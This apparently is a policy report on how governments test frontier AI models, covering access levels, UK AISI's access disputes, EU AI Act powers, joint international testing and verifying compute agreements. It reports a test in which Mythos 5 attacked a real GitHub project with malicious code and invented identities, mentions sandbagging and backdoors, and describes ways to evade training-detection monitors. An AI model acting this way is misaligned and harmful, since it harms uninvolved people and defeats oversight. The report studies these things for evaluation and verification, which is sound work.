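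AL2 also lets testers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. A model trained to refuse questions about weapons may still have the relevant knowledge, and a little fine-tuning can bring it out. Without fine-tuning, testers at AL1 have to trust that the developer's refusal-free version shows everything the model can do. Testers at AL2 can also see how the filters respond to each request, which helps them search for attacks that get through.

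AL3 gives testers full access to the model's internal workings, including its activations, the numbers that pass through the network, and its gradients, which show how small changes would affect the output. This could help them catch sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly in a test, since its replies may look like real failures. It also helps them find backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour and are very hard to detect by sending requests. The developer would also share full reports of its own tests, so that outsiders could check whether it had published only the flattering results.

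The evidence for AL3 comes from open-weight models. When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried AL3 methods on closed models, so the benefit for those models was still a prediction.

OpenAI has since moved some way in this direction, signing agreements in November with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, they can see versions of a model from partway through training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the staff responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The information they get seems close to AL3. But all four are private organisations, and OpenAI connects the work with its commitments under a White House accord. Foreign governments can read what the assessors publish but get no right to run their own tests.

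Developers have reasons to be careful about giving testers this access. An outsider can use log-probabilities to work out parts of a model's design, and a leaked list of filter weaknesses would help criminals. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping the weights on the developer's servers and letting testers work through a restricted connection or on site. They think frontier developers can already provide AL2, which seems reasonable because developers have offered most of its elements before, though not always together.

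Testing time may be the easiest part of access to improve. Charnock and colleagues set a minimum of 20 business days for AL1 and AL2, and more for AL3, because testers need time to design tasks, fix faulty ones and repeat the model's attempts. Some developers have given UK AISI AL2-style detail about safeguards, but such detail is of little use without time to read it, and UK AISI had less than a quarter of the AL1 minimum to test Sonnet 4.5.

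### Access by agreement

UK AISI gets models before launch through voluntary agreements with the main developers. Companies had already accepted the idea of outside evaluation in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, and Britain could offer them a well-funded team. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts US CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. According to CEPA, UK AISI was the only non-American body with access to Mythos Preview to evaluate its safety in April 2026.

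This arrangement faltered on 1 September, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners and UK AISI did not receive it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a syndicated Bloomberg story. Anthropic's launch announcement said that only US organisations had the model and that the company was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners.

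On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

On 22 September, two days before the Politico report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reported that UK AISI would not get access to these models either, but neither company confirmed this. The evidence is strong for the White House request and for Mythos 5.1, but weaker for these three models.

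A senior US official gave Politico two reasons: the developers are American, and the White House wants to make sure that US systems are secure before partners receive the models. Mint, which relayed the report, adds that recent tests had shown some models hacking into outside systems. The security argument has some force, because if a new model can find unknown flaws in government networks, each additional group with access adds some risk until someone repairs the flaws. But Britain also has networks to protect, and UK AISI would have used the model to learn what threats those networks faced.

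The official also said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with the fact that UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release in early September. US testers may have already finished testing Astra, or the White House may have applied its policy unevenly. Either way, a British official planning the autumn's tests could not have known which models UK AISI would be able to test.

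UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access" to Mythos 5.1. He also pointed to Astra and said the institute's relationships let it test a range of models that represent jumps in capability across the industry.

His argument is partly right. If two developers reach similar capabilities at about the same time, testing one model gives a fair idea of what the other can do. But it doesn't show how well the other developer's safeguards work, because a weakness in Anthropic's filters will not show up in a test of OpenAI's.

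*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the episode raised fears in Britain that Washington alone would review frontier AI. The state of the American testing body, US CAISI, gives other countries reason to share that fear. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to Associated Press, it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and the administration had asked its officials to report informally to the White House. If that body tests a model first and publishes nothing, allies must wait to test the model themselves or trust what Washington tells them.

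The White House reversed its position within three weeks of the Politico report. On 11 October the Telegraph reported, according to The Straits Times, that US developers could again give UK AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. The Telegraph wrote that he had lobbied for the change. Narayan credited a recent summit attended by King Charles III, where ministers and technology executives had talked.

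Narayan named only one of the models under test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google had already announced Argon at the end of September, so testing it does not by itself show that pre-launch access had resumed. Narayan's announcement also left unclear whether UK AISI would get Mythos 5.1. When reporters asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

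Britain's experience shows that voluntary access is useful but insecure. UK AISI's skill and good relations gave it access to models that it had no legal right to test. But it lost access to Mythos 5.1 without an explanation, and an informal request from one White House office was enough to interrupt a system that had taken three years to build. The institute's skill and relations probably helped it regain access quickly, but a country with a smaller institute and fewer contacts in Washington could expect to wait longer.

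### Access by law

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers that UK AISI lacks. The Act covers companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever those companies have their headquarters. It puts heavier duties on models with "systemic risk", a category that it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Most duties for new models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Four articles matter most for testing:

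- Article 91 lets the Commission request a developer's documentation and any other information that it needs to check compliance. The request has to state its purpose and set a deadline.
- Article 92 lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, evaluate a model itself. It can do so if the documents are insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the work.
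- Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access to a model is one of the grounds, and so is supplying misleading information.

For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. In principle, the Commission could also get more access to a model than UK AISI usually has, since "other technical means" could include the internal access that Charnock and colleagues classify as AL2 and AL3.

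The Commission started with the mildest of these powers, sending requests for information in late August. Documents can show which tests a developer ran and what it found, but the AI Office would have to run its own evaluation under Article 92 to find anything the developer failed to look for.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary document that sets out one way to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta has refused. Before launching a model with systemic risk, signatories promise to bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as run their own tests. They don't need independent evaluators if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and found none.

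The Code requires "appropriate" access for evaluators without defining it precisely. It mentions three possible standards: best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match these to their three levels and conclude that AL1 is the minimum. They also read the Code as treating 20 business days as enough for most evaluations. But they acknowledge that the text is open to interpretation, and a developer's lawyers may well read it more narrowly. The Code leaves the choice of evaluators largely to the developer and guarantees no role for UK AISI or any other government institute.

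The Act also generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Article 92 therefore applies most clearly to models already on sale in Europe, by which point much of the value of early testing is lost. Before launch, the EU depends mainly on what signatories have promised in the Code.

The Act is also weakest in the situation Britain faced in September. Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to US organisations, so it had probably not placed the model on the EU market, and the Commission would struggle to demand access to it. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, negotiated access to the earlier Mythos 5. Anthropic had proposed giving it access in late May, but talks over the type and scope, complicated by the US export controls, lasted until September. ENISA still did not get Mythos 5.1, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months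 after model's release* (2026).

Legal demands could also delay a model's release in Europe. Twenty business days is four weeks, and a developer that finds the process slow can launch in the United States first. Meta withheld some Llama models from the EU in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation. A month's delay would be a nuisance for most businesses, but European network defenders could spend that month facing attackers who already had the new model. Charnock and colleagues also point out that a developer may keep changing a model during those four weeks, so the version evaluators test may differ from the final product.

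The greatest uncertainty is how Washington would react. If the US government repeated its order of June 2026, a developer could face prosecution at home for giving European testers the access that Article 92 requires. The developer would probably accept a fine or leave the European market rather than break US law. Washington could also retaliate against the EU directly. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. His threat was not about model testing, and the US government may tolerate evaluations that happen quietly. But the Commission has to consider the risk of retaliation before it uses its strongest powers.

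The EU's powers still have some advantage over a voluntary agreement. A developer can let an agreement lapse without giving a reason, but if it refuses a formal demand it has to defend itself, possibly in court. The Commission's position is strong because few developers want to lose the European market. New Zealand could copy all four articles into its own law, but a developer would lose little by leaving New Zealand.

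The two routes can support each other. Good relations help testers see a model before launch, and the prospect of a formal demand gives a developer some reason to maintain them. Britain has no comparable legal power, and the EU has not yet shown that it can use its power to obtain a model from an unwilling American company.

### What testers can do after release

A government that doesn't test a model before launch can still learn a good deal afterwards. If a closed model is on public sale, government testers can buy access and try to get past its filters, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. The results are relevant because criminals will face the same filters. However, the testers would still know little about what the model could do without its filters, and the developer could close their account.

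Testing after release can go further with the developer's help. In a cyber test in July 2026, a month after Mythos 5 first went to partners, the model's task was to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, it attacked a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It submitted malicious code to the project and invented identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The attack failed, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

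UK AISI and Anthropic investigated the incident and published their findings on 23 October. Anthropic repeatedly restarted the test from one point in the record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, and three other models did so in 0% to 13%. UK AISI found that Mythos 5 often continued even after repeatedly receiving information that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. In its reasoning, it frequently treated real targets as simulated. Ordinary customers could not have run this investigation. Anthropic had disabled the safeguards that its general-release models carry, and the investigators needed the model's reasoning and a full record of the test. They also needed time, and published their findings more than two months after the incident.

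Open-weight models are the easiest to test after release. Any institute with enough computing power can download the weights, examine the model's internal workings and train it further without asking anyone. This gives it most of the model access in AL3 from the day of publication, though usually little information about the training data. UK AISI has used this access to compare open and closed models on cyber tasks, and found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

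The shrinking gap between closed and open models affects the value of early access. Testers who examine a new closed model can estimate the capabilities of models that anyone will be able to download about half a year later, and network defenders can use that time to prepare. A country that tests only open models gets accurate results, but by then attackers can download the same models.

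## How several governments can share the work of testing

Few governments can afford a testing institute as large as Britain's, whose annual budget is nearly $90 million according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*. A smaller country can still contribute to serious testing if several governments divide the work. Ten institutes and government offices have been practising joint testing since 2024, mostly on open-weight models.

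### What governments can pool

Test tasks are the easiest thing to share. Writing a task, making sure it has a solution and building the tools the model will use all take work, but copying a finished task takes almost none. Institutes still have to be careful with their best tasks, because a task that leaks onto the web may end up in a model's training data and stop being a fair test.

Software for running and scoring tests is easy to copy, and Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect are free to download. Secure computers matter mainly for open-weight models and confidential tasks, since a closed model normally runs on the developer's servers. Specialists are the scarcest resource. A tester can't work at two institutes at once, but institutes can lend each other staff or read the records of each other's tests.

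Languages may be the best reason to cooperate, because no institute has native speakers of them all. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment that put 75 harmful requests to a small Llama model in six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, so testing only in English would have found no problem, but it gave between five and eight in each of Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. These counts are rough, because software did the translation and another model judged the answers.

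Test results are as easy to copy as test tasks, and they are more sensitive. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network would help attackers as well as the network's defenders.

### The international network and its joint exercises

In Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to create a network of AI safety institutes, according to the Atlantic Council's *Advancing AI safety requires international collaboration. Here's what should happen next*. The network first met that November in San Francisco. Norway does not belong to the network, whose members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

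For the first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers gave the same public tests to the same open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B. *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, reports that the three teams' scores on school maths problems differed by more than five percentage points. The teams exchanged code and logs, and found that they had set different limits on answer length and that their software extracted final answers differently. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the other two.

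The teams wanted to know whether they could reproduce each other's scores, and at first they could not. On a reading test, the scores ranged from 73.3 for Britain to 82.7 for the United States, whose team had put more effort into the instructions it gave the model. The tests had little to do with dangerous abilities.

The second exercise, in February 2025, dealt mainly with languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks, and native speakers checked the replies. Safeguards in other languages were generally a little weaker than in English. In Cantonese, Malay and Kiswahili, among others, the models sometimes gave a warning and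 then part of the harmful instructions. Each language's results came from a single run, so small differences between languages mean little.

The third and largest exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The datasets listed in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, by Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), add up to 158 tasks, and the exercise covered nine languages. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives a total of about 1,500 tasks, evidently because it counts each translation separately. The safer of the two models tested behaved acceptably in at most 57% of tasks in any language, and the other in at most 35%.

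This exercise also used two further models to score the agents' behaviour automatically. One model's scores differed from those of human reviewers in about 23% of cases and the other's in about 28%. In most languages the models' scores were too lenient. Institutes that want to pool results in several languages therefore still need people who can read those languages.

Britain led the part on hacking. Testers from Britain, the EU AI Office and Australia ran public tasks on two open-weight models, starting from the same settings, and then each changed something to see if it affected the results. Doubling the limit of 2.5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, but a later model, Mythos Preview, was still making progress near 100 million tokens. The testers also found faults in the simulated computers in 13–40% of the tasks that the models failed, so the results may understate what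 the models could do.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, used published records to see who did what in three testing exercises. Singapore and Britain led part of each exercise and ran models in all three. Australia ran models in the second and third, and France, South Korea and the EU only in the third. The records show no model runs by Canada or Kenya. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, but Singapore ran them. Adan and colleagues caution that the reports may leave out some work and don't show whether Canada and Kenya chose their roles.

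In December 2025 the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The British government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the change of name to the network's evolving priorities. The members have since concentrated on agreeing on evaluation methods. Early in 2026 they published principles such as stating an evaluation's purpose in advance and describing its methods well enough for others to repeat it (UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*).

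In July they met again in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, which covers choosing tests, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping proper logs. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that further guidance, particularly on agents, will follow. But Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise later than July 2025. The network's members have learned a good deal about comparing results, but none of its exercises was designed to decide whether a new frontier model was safe to launch.

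### What governments have signed and what they have done

The most recent agreement is between Britain and Norway. On 12 November 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, signed a statement of intent that commits them to "explore collaboration" in six areas, including defence and computing infrastructure (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

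One of the six is cooperation between UK AISI and AI Norway. The two bodies are to share best practice on security, testing and evaluation, partly through their countries' cybersecurity agencies, and to exchange knowledge of what advanced models can do. This could be valuable for Norway, which is outside the network, because it provides a direct connection to the network's coordinator. But the ministers did not promise joint tests, access to unreleased models or money. The statement creates no legal obligations, and cooperation depends on available resources.

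Britain and Canada renewed their 2024 AI security partnership on 13 October. They promised regular exchanges on model capabilities and test methods, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), and can share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. They are still only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Britain and Australia signed a memorandum in May that also covers shared information and research and allows for staff exchanges, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

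The completed work predates the 2026 agreements, and most of it went through the network. Singapore has led the language testing and supplied the software. Japan helped lead the second exercise, contributed a Japanese safety dataset and ran its own tests. The EU AI Office advised on the second exercise and ran hacking tests in the third. Canada translated prompts, checked answers in Cantonese and Farsi, and analysed hacking transcripts. These contributions are better evidence of what each institute can do than the 2026 agreements are, because the governments have published little about what those agreements have produced.

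### How much pooling improves a result

Suppose a model completes a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, as Mythos Preview did on one of UK AISI's networks. The best single estimate of its success rate is 30%, but with so few attempts luck plays a large part. Statisticians often use the Wilson interval to show the range of true rates that fits such a result. If *p* is the share of successes and *n* the number of runs, the 95% interval is:

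(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 11% to 60%. A government could hardly plan around that, since the model might fail nearly every time or succeed more often than not. If five institutes make 10 runs each and record 15 successes in total, the estimate is still 30%, but the interval narrows to about 19% to 44%, which is about half as wide. Halving it again would take about 200 runs in total.

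One institute could get the same precision by making all 50 runs itself, but pooling runs with other institutes helps when it lacks the money or time. At 100 million tokens per run, 50 runs could use 5 billion tokens, and some developers have given testers less than a week. Five institutes with access to the model could share the cost and the work of checking the records.

The calculation is valid only if all five institutes use the same model version, tools, instructions, token limit and scoring. Suppose three institutes set a high token limit and each see 5 successes in 10 runs, while the other two set a low limit and see none. The total is again 15 in 50, and the formula again gives 19% to 44%. But the model's observed success rate was 50% with the high limit and zero with the low one, and the pooled interval contains neither. More runs with the same mixture would narrow the interval without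 making it more informative.

In the network's first exercise, the British and American scores on the reading test were more than nine points apart, although each had a stated uncertainty of less than half a point. The gap came from differences between the two set-ups, so extra runs would not have closed it.

Different set-ups are useful when institutes choose them deliberately and report them separately. In the imaginary case, the high-limit runs give an interval of about 33% to 67% and the low-limit runs 0% to 16%, which suggests that an attacker's budget matters a great deal. The hacking part of the third exercise roughly followed this plan, starting with common settings and then varying them. Even 50 identical runs measure success on only one simulated network, so at some point five institutes would learn more by building different ones.

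### Three ways to divide the work

Governments could give each institute its own subject, let one institute lead, or agree to accept each other's results (mutual recognition). The choice affects who needs the developer's permission and who finds out what the tests showed.

| | Each specialises | One leads | Mutual recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access from the developer | Every institute, for its own subject | The lead institute | Whichever institute tests that model |
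| Who sees confidential findings | The specialist and any partners it briefs | The lead, which decides what to pass on | The tester, while the others get enough detail to judge the work |
| What happens when results disagree | Disagreements rarely appear, because nobody else ran the same test | The lead decides, unless partners have the logs to challenge it | The institutes compare set-ups and rerun the test, and a government can reject the result |

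Britain and the United States tried something close to specialisation in 2024. They ran "separate but complementary" tests on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared the results, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024). Dividing the tests avoids duplicated work but makes mistakes harder to catch. If Singapore's institute had been the only one to run the maths test that year, its score of 89.9% would probably have gone unchallenged.

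A single lead makes it easier to keep set-ups identical, and the network's exercises mostly worked this way, with a lead for each part. But partners may then know about problems they cannot fix. In the third exercise, the automatic judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan reviewers were well placed to spot the errors in Kiswahili, but Singapore controlled the scoring. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the work, and be free to publish separately and reuse the tools it helped to build.

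Mutual recognition would suit developers, who could satisfy several governments with one test. None of the agreements that Britain signed in 2026 provides for it. The Canadian agreement comes closest. It includes plans for standards that would help each country recognise good security practices, but this falls short of accepting the other country's assessment of a model. The European Commission could use a British result as evidence, but by law it would still have to decide for itself whether a developer had complied with the AI Act.

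For most middle powers, a mixture looks better than any of the three alone. Institutes could specialise, accept each other's routine results and have a second institute repeat the most important tests. This costs more than pure specialisation but gives them a chance to catch errors like Singapore's.

### Objections to sharing

Secrecy rules may prevent institutes from sharing the findings that matter most. A developer may show UK AISI how its filters work on condition that nobody else sees the details, and intelligence agencies have their own rules. Five Eyes channels help Britain, Canada and Australia, but they exclude Japan, Norway, Singapore and the EU.

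Some of this secrecy is sensible, and institutes can work within it. The Canadian AI Safety Institute argued for openness about an evaluation's purpose and methods in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of the network's 2026 series. It would withhold sensitive material such as jailbreak methods and datasets on chemical or biological weapons. A partner that knows how severe a flaw is can start preparing without seeing the working attack, but it would have to trust the institute that found the flaw.

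Other countries might also come to depend too heavily on UK AISI, which has the largest known budget, coordinates the network and has had early access to many models. A cut in its funding would then weaken everyone's testing. The joint exercises are somewhat reassuring, because Singapore has led as often as Britain and several other members can run models themselves. But the exercises used mostly open-weight models, and an institute with experience of those still needs permission to test a closed one. In September 2026, Norway and Finland led a call for control of frontier models and for trusted evaluation in all regions. Achieving that would mean giving countries such as Kenya more than translation work.

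British taxpayers could reasonably object to paying for results that other countries use for free. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) quotes Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, saying that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from UK AISI's work. But sharing a finished report costs Britain little, and partners can contribute work in return. Kenya gave the network fraud tasks and Canada gave it work in Farsi, both of which British testers would have struggled to produce. Britain could also reserve its most detailed findings for governments that contribute staff, tasks or computing power. This rule would disadvantage poorer countries unless it gave generous credit for small contributions.

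The most serious objection is that one refusal could shut out the whole group. If ten governments rely on UK AISI and a developer turns it away, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, all ten lose their source of information about the model. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* argues for institutes as nodes in a network and compares them to the internet, which is resilient because no single authority runs it. The comparison holds only partly, because internet traffic can take another route when one fails, but testers can reach a closed model only through its developer.

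Separate access agreements would still help if a developer fell out with one government. They would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, because no organisation outside the United States had it. Joint testing could even make access harder if a developer that trusts British officials fears that its secrets will reach nine other governments. Institutes could reduce that fear by asking for the developer's consent before they pass on confidential details.

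Developers have shown some willingness to accept outside testing. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI joined Canada and other governments in signing the declaration in November 2026. The companies that signed agreed to permit some independent testing, but this does not guarantee that any particular institute will see the next model before launch.

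## How an agreement on frontier AI could be verified, and what middle powers could contribute

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines what it would take to verify a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China that neither would start a very large training run without announcing it and letting monitors follow it. Both countries could keep developing AI, but each would get some warning of what the other was doing. Testing institutes could not verify such an agreement on their own, because tests of released models cannot show whether another model is being trained in secret.

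### What inspectors would have to check

Inspectors would need to know where the large stocks of AI chips are, because they can't monitor a data centre they don't know about. At each site, they would have to find out whether anyone was training a model above the agreed size and whether the operator had described its work honestly. An operator might report that it is using 20,000 chips to answer customers' questions when it is using a third of them to train a new model. If the agreement also required safety tests, inspectors would have to confirm that the developer had run them on the same model it released.

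*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) treats locating chips, ruling out a large training run and confirming that evaluations are authentic as separate goals. Part of the last goal is fairly easy. Testers can compute a hash of the file containing a model's weights. The hash is a short code that changes if the file changes, so inspectors can later compare it with the hash of the released file to check whether the developer altered the model after the tests. Inspectors would still have to monitor the data centre to know which file the developer's servers were running.

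The difficulty of verification also depends on where an agreement sets its limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. A lower limit means more sites to watch, because a smaller data centre could exceed it.

### Chip registers and supplier records

A chip register would record the serial number, owner and location of every advanced AI chip. It would need reports from manufacturers and owners, and occasional visits to confirm that the chips were at their registered locations. Few companies would have to report on production. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think this concentration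 already makes it feasible to track new chips.

Existing chips are harder to trace. Epoch AI could link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It had traced only 15% of the chips to specific data centres, though it was looking only for large facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest but would leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred hidden sites with 10,000 chips each.

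A state could evade a register by buying chips through shell companies or smugglers. Epoch AI attributes a large share of China's compute to smuggling, which suggests how much a register could miss. The register would also need Beijing's cooperation to cover chips that China makes itself.

### Satellites and electricity records

Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's consent, mainly by their cooling equipment. A program by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's description of sites by size, measured in Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent. The last column shows how long each site would take to reach 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, if every chip ran at 40% of its top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

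| Chips | Power | Appearance from outside | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant, difficult to conceal | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large water-cooled plant, unusual on a building of this size | 4 weeks |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on a hospital or hotel | 10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 years |

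Satellites could therefore help enforce a high limit but not a low one. A site slightly too small for them to detect reliably could pass 10²⁵ operations in just over a month, but would need most of a year to reach 10²⁶.

Electricity companies could help find hidden sites by identifying customers that draw the same high load day and night. But cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories also draw steady loads, and a hidden site could generate its own power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state deliberately conceals its facilities, inspectors cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The 10,000 figure rests on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

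### Visits to data centres

Inspectors at a known site could count the chips, compare serial numbers with the register, look for unrecorded cables and install tamper-proof cameras. They would need permission from the government and the operator, but little new technology. But a visit would not show what the chips were calculating, and an operator warned in advance could pause a forbidden job until the inspectors left.

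Inspectors could also use visits to gather detailed information about a data centre's hardware and its vulnerabilities, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*. Daley sees this as a general problem, because any access that reassures a rival may also help that rival in a later conflict.

The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem in early 1963 while negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit suspicious sites. Khrushchev offered three visits a year and Washington asked for seven. Daley notes that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed later that year left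 out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspection. An AI agreement could likewise end up covering only what is easy to check.

### Power measurements inside a known site

During training, thousands of chips usually alternate between calculating at high power and exchanging results at lower power, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a method that tracks this cycle in readings from a meter on a data centre's power supply, even when its pace drifts. In simulations where the operator wasn't hiding anything, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

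They also tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step succeeded, hiding training in up to 73% of five-minute readings, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small training experiments, this variation increased the computing needed for an equally good model by 93–267%. If that held at scale, a cheat who would normally need 10,000 chips would need about 19,000 to 37,000 to finish in the same time, and that many would be harder to hide.

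But all the power readings came from a model of a data centre, and nobody had yet tried the method on a real facility with many chips. The method detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle would set off false alarms.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current that one Nvidia H200 chip drew during permitted work and trained a detector to flag anything that looked different. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of five-second samples of hidden training, although it had been given no examples of it. When he ran the detector continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training that he had inserted between permitted tasks, usually within about three seconds.

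An operator could still defeat this detector by corrupting the recording of permitted work. The detector uses part of that recording to set how unusual a reading must be to trigger an alarm. When Kimpson added 18 samples of training, equal to a minute and a half, to the 340 samples in that part, the detector completely missed one type of hidden training and raised no alarm on permitted work. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording closely. The experiment also used a very small AI model and a sensor on the chip's supply cable, and fitting such sensors to 10,000 chips would be laborious.

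Power readings are better at showing what kind of work is running than how much. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much computation could be hidden, because the energy a calculation needs varies so much.

### Monitoring network traffic

Chips that train a model together exchange large amounts of data, so devices on the cables between them could reveal much about what they are computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes such devices among six possible layers of verification, each meant to provide evidence independently of the others. Some could be fitted to existing chips, but the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware. Nobody has yet shown how to confirm from the traffic between chips that they ran only the work their operator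 declared.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring only the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. A device would compute hashes of all the data passing through and send them to the inspectors, while the operator kept the original data. The inspectors could later pick some of the hashes and demand the matching data, which a secure facility would check without showing it to them. The operator could not alter the data without being detected, because it would no longer match the hash.

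The operator would also worry that the device was sending secrets to the inspectors. Cankaya and colleagues add an optical splitter, a passive component that gives the operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls. The device would also change the timing of messages and some of their technical fields so that the operator couldn't use them to send hidden data.

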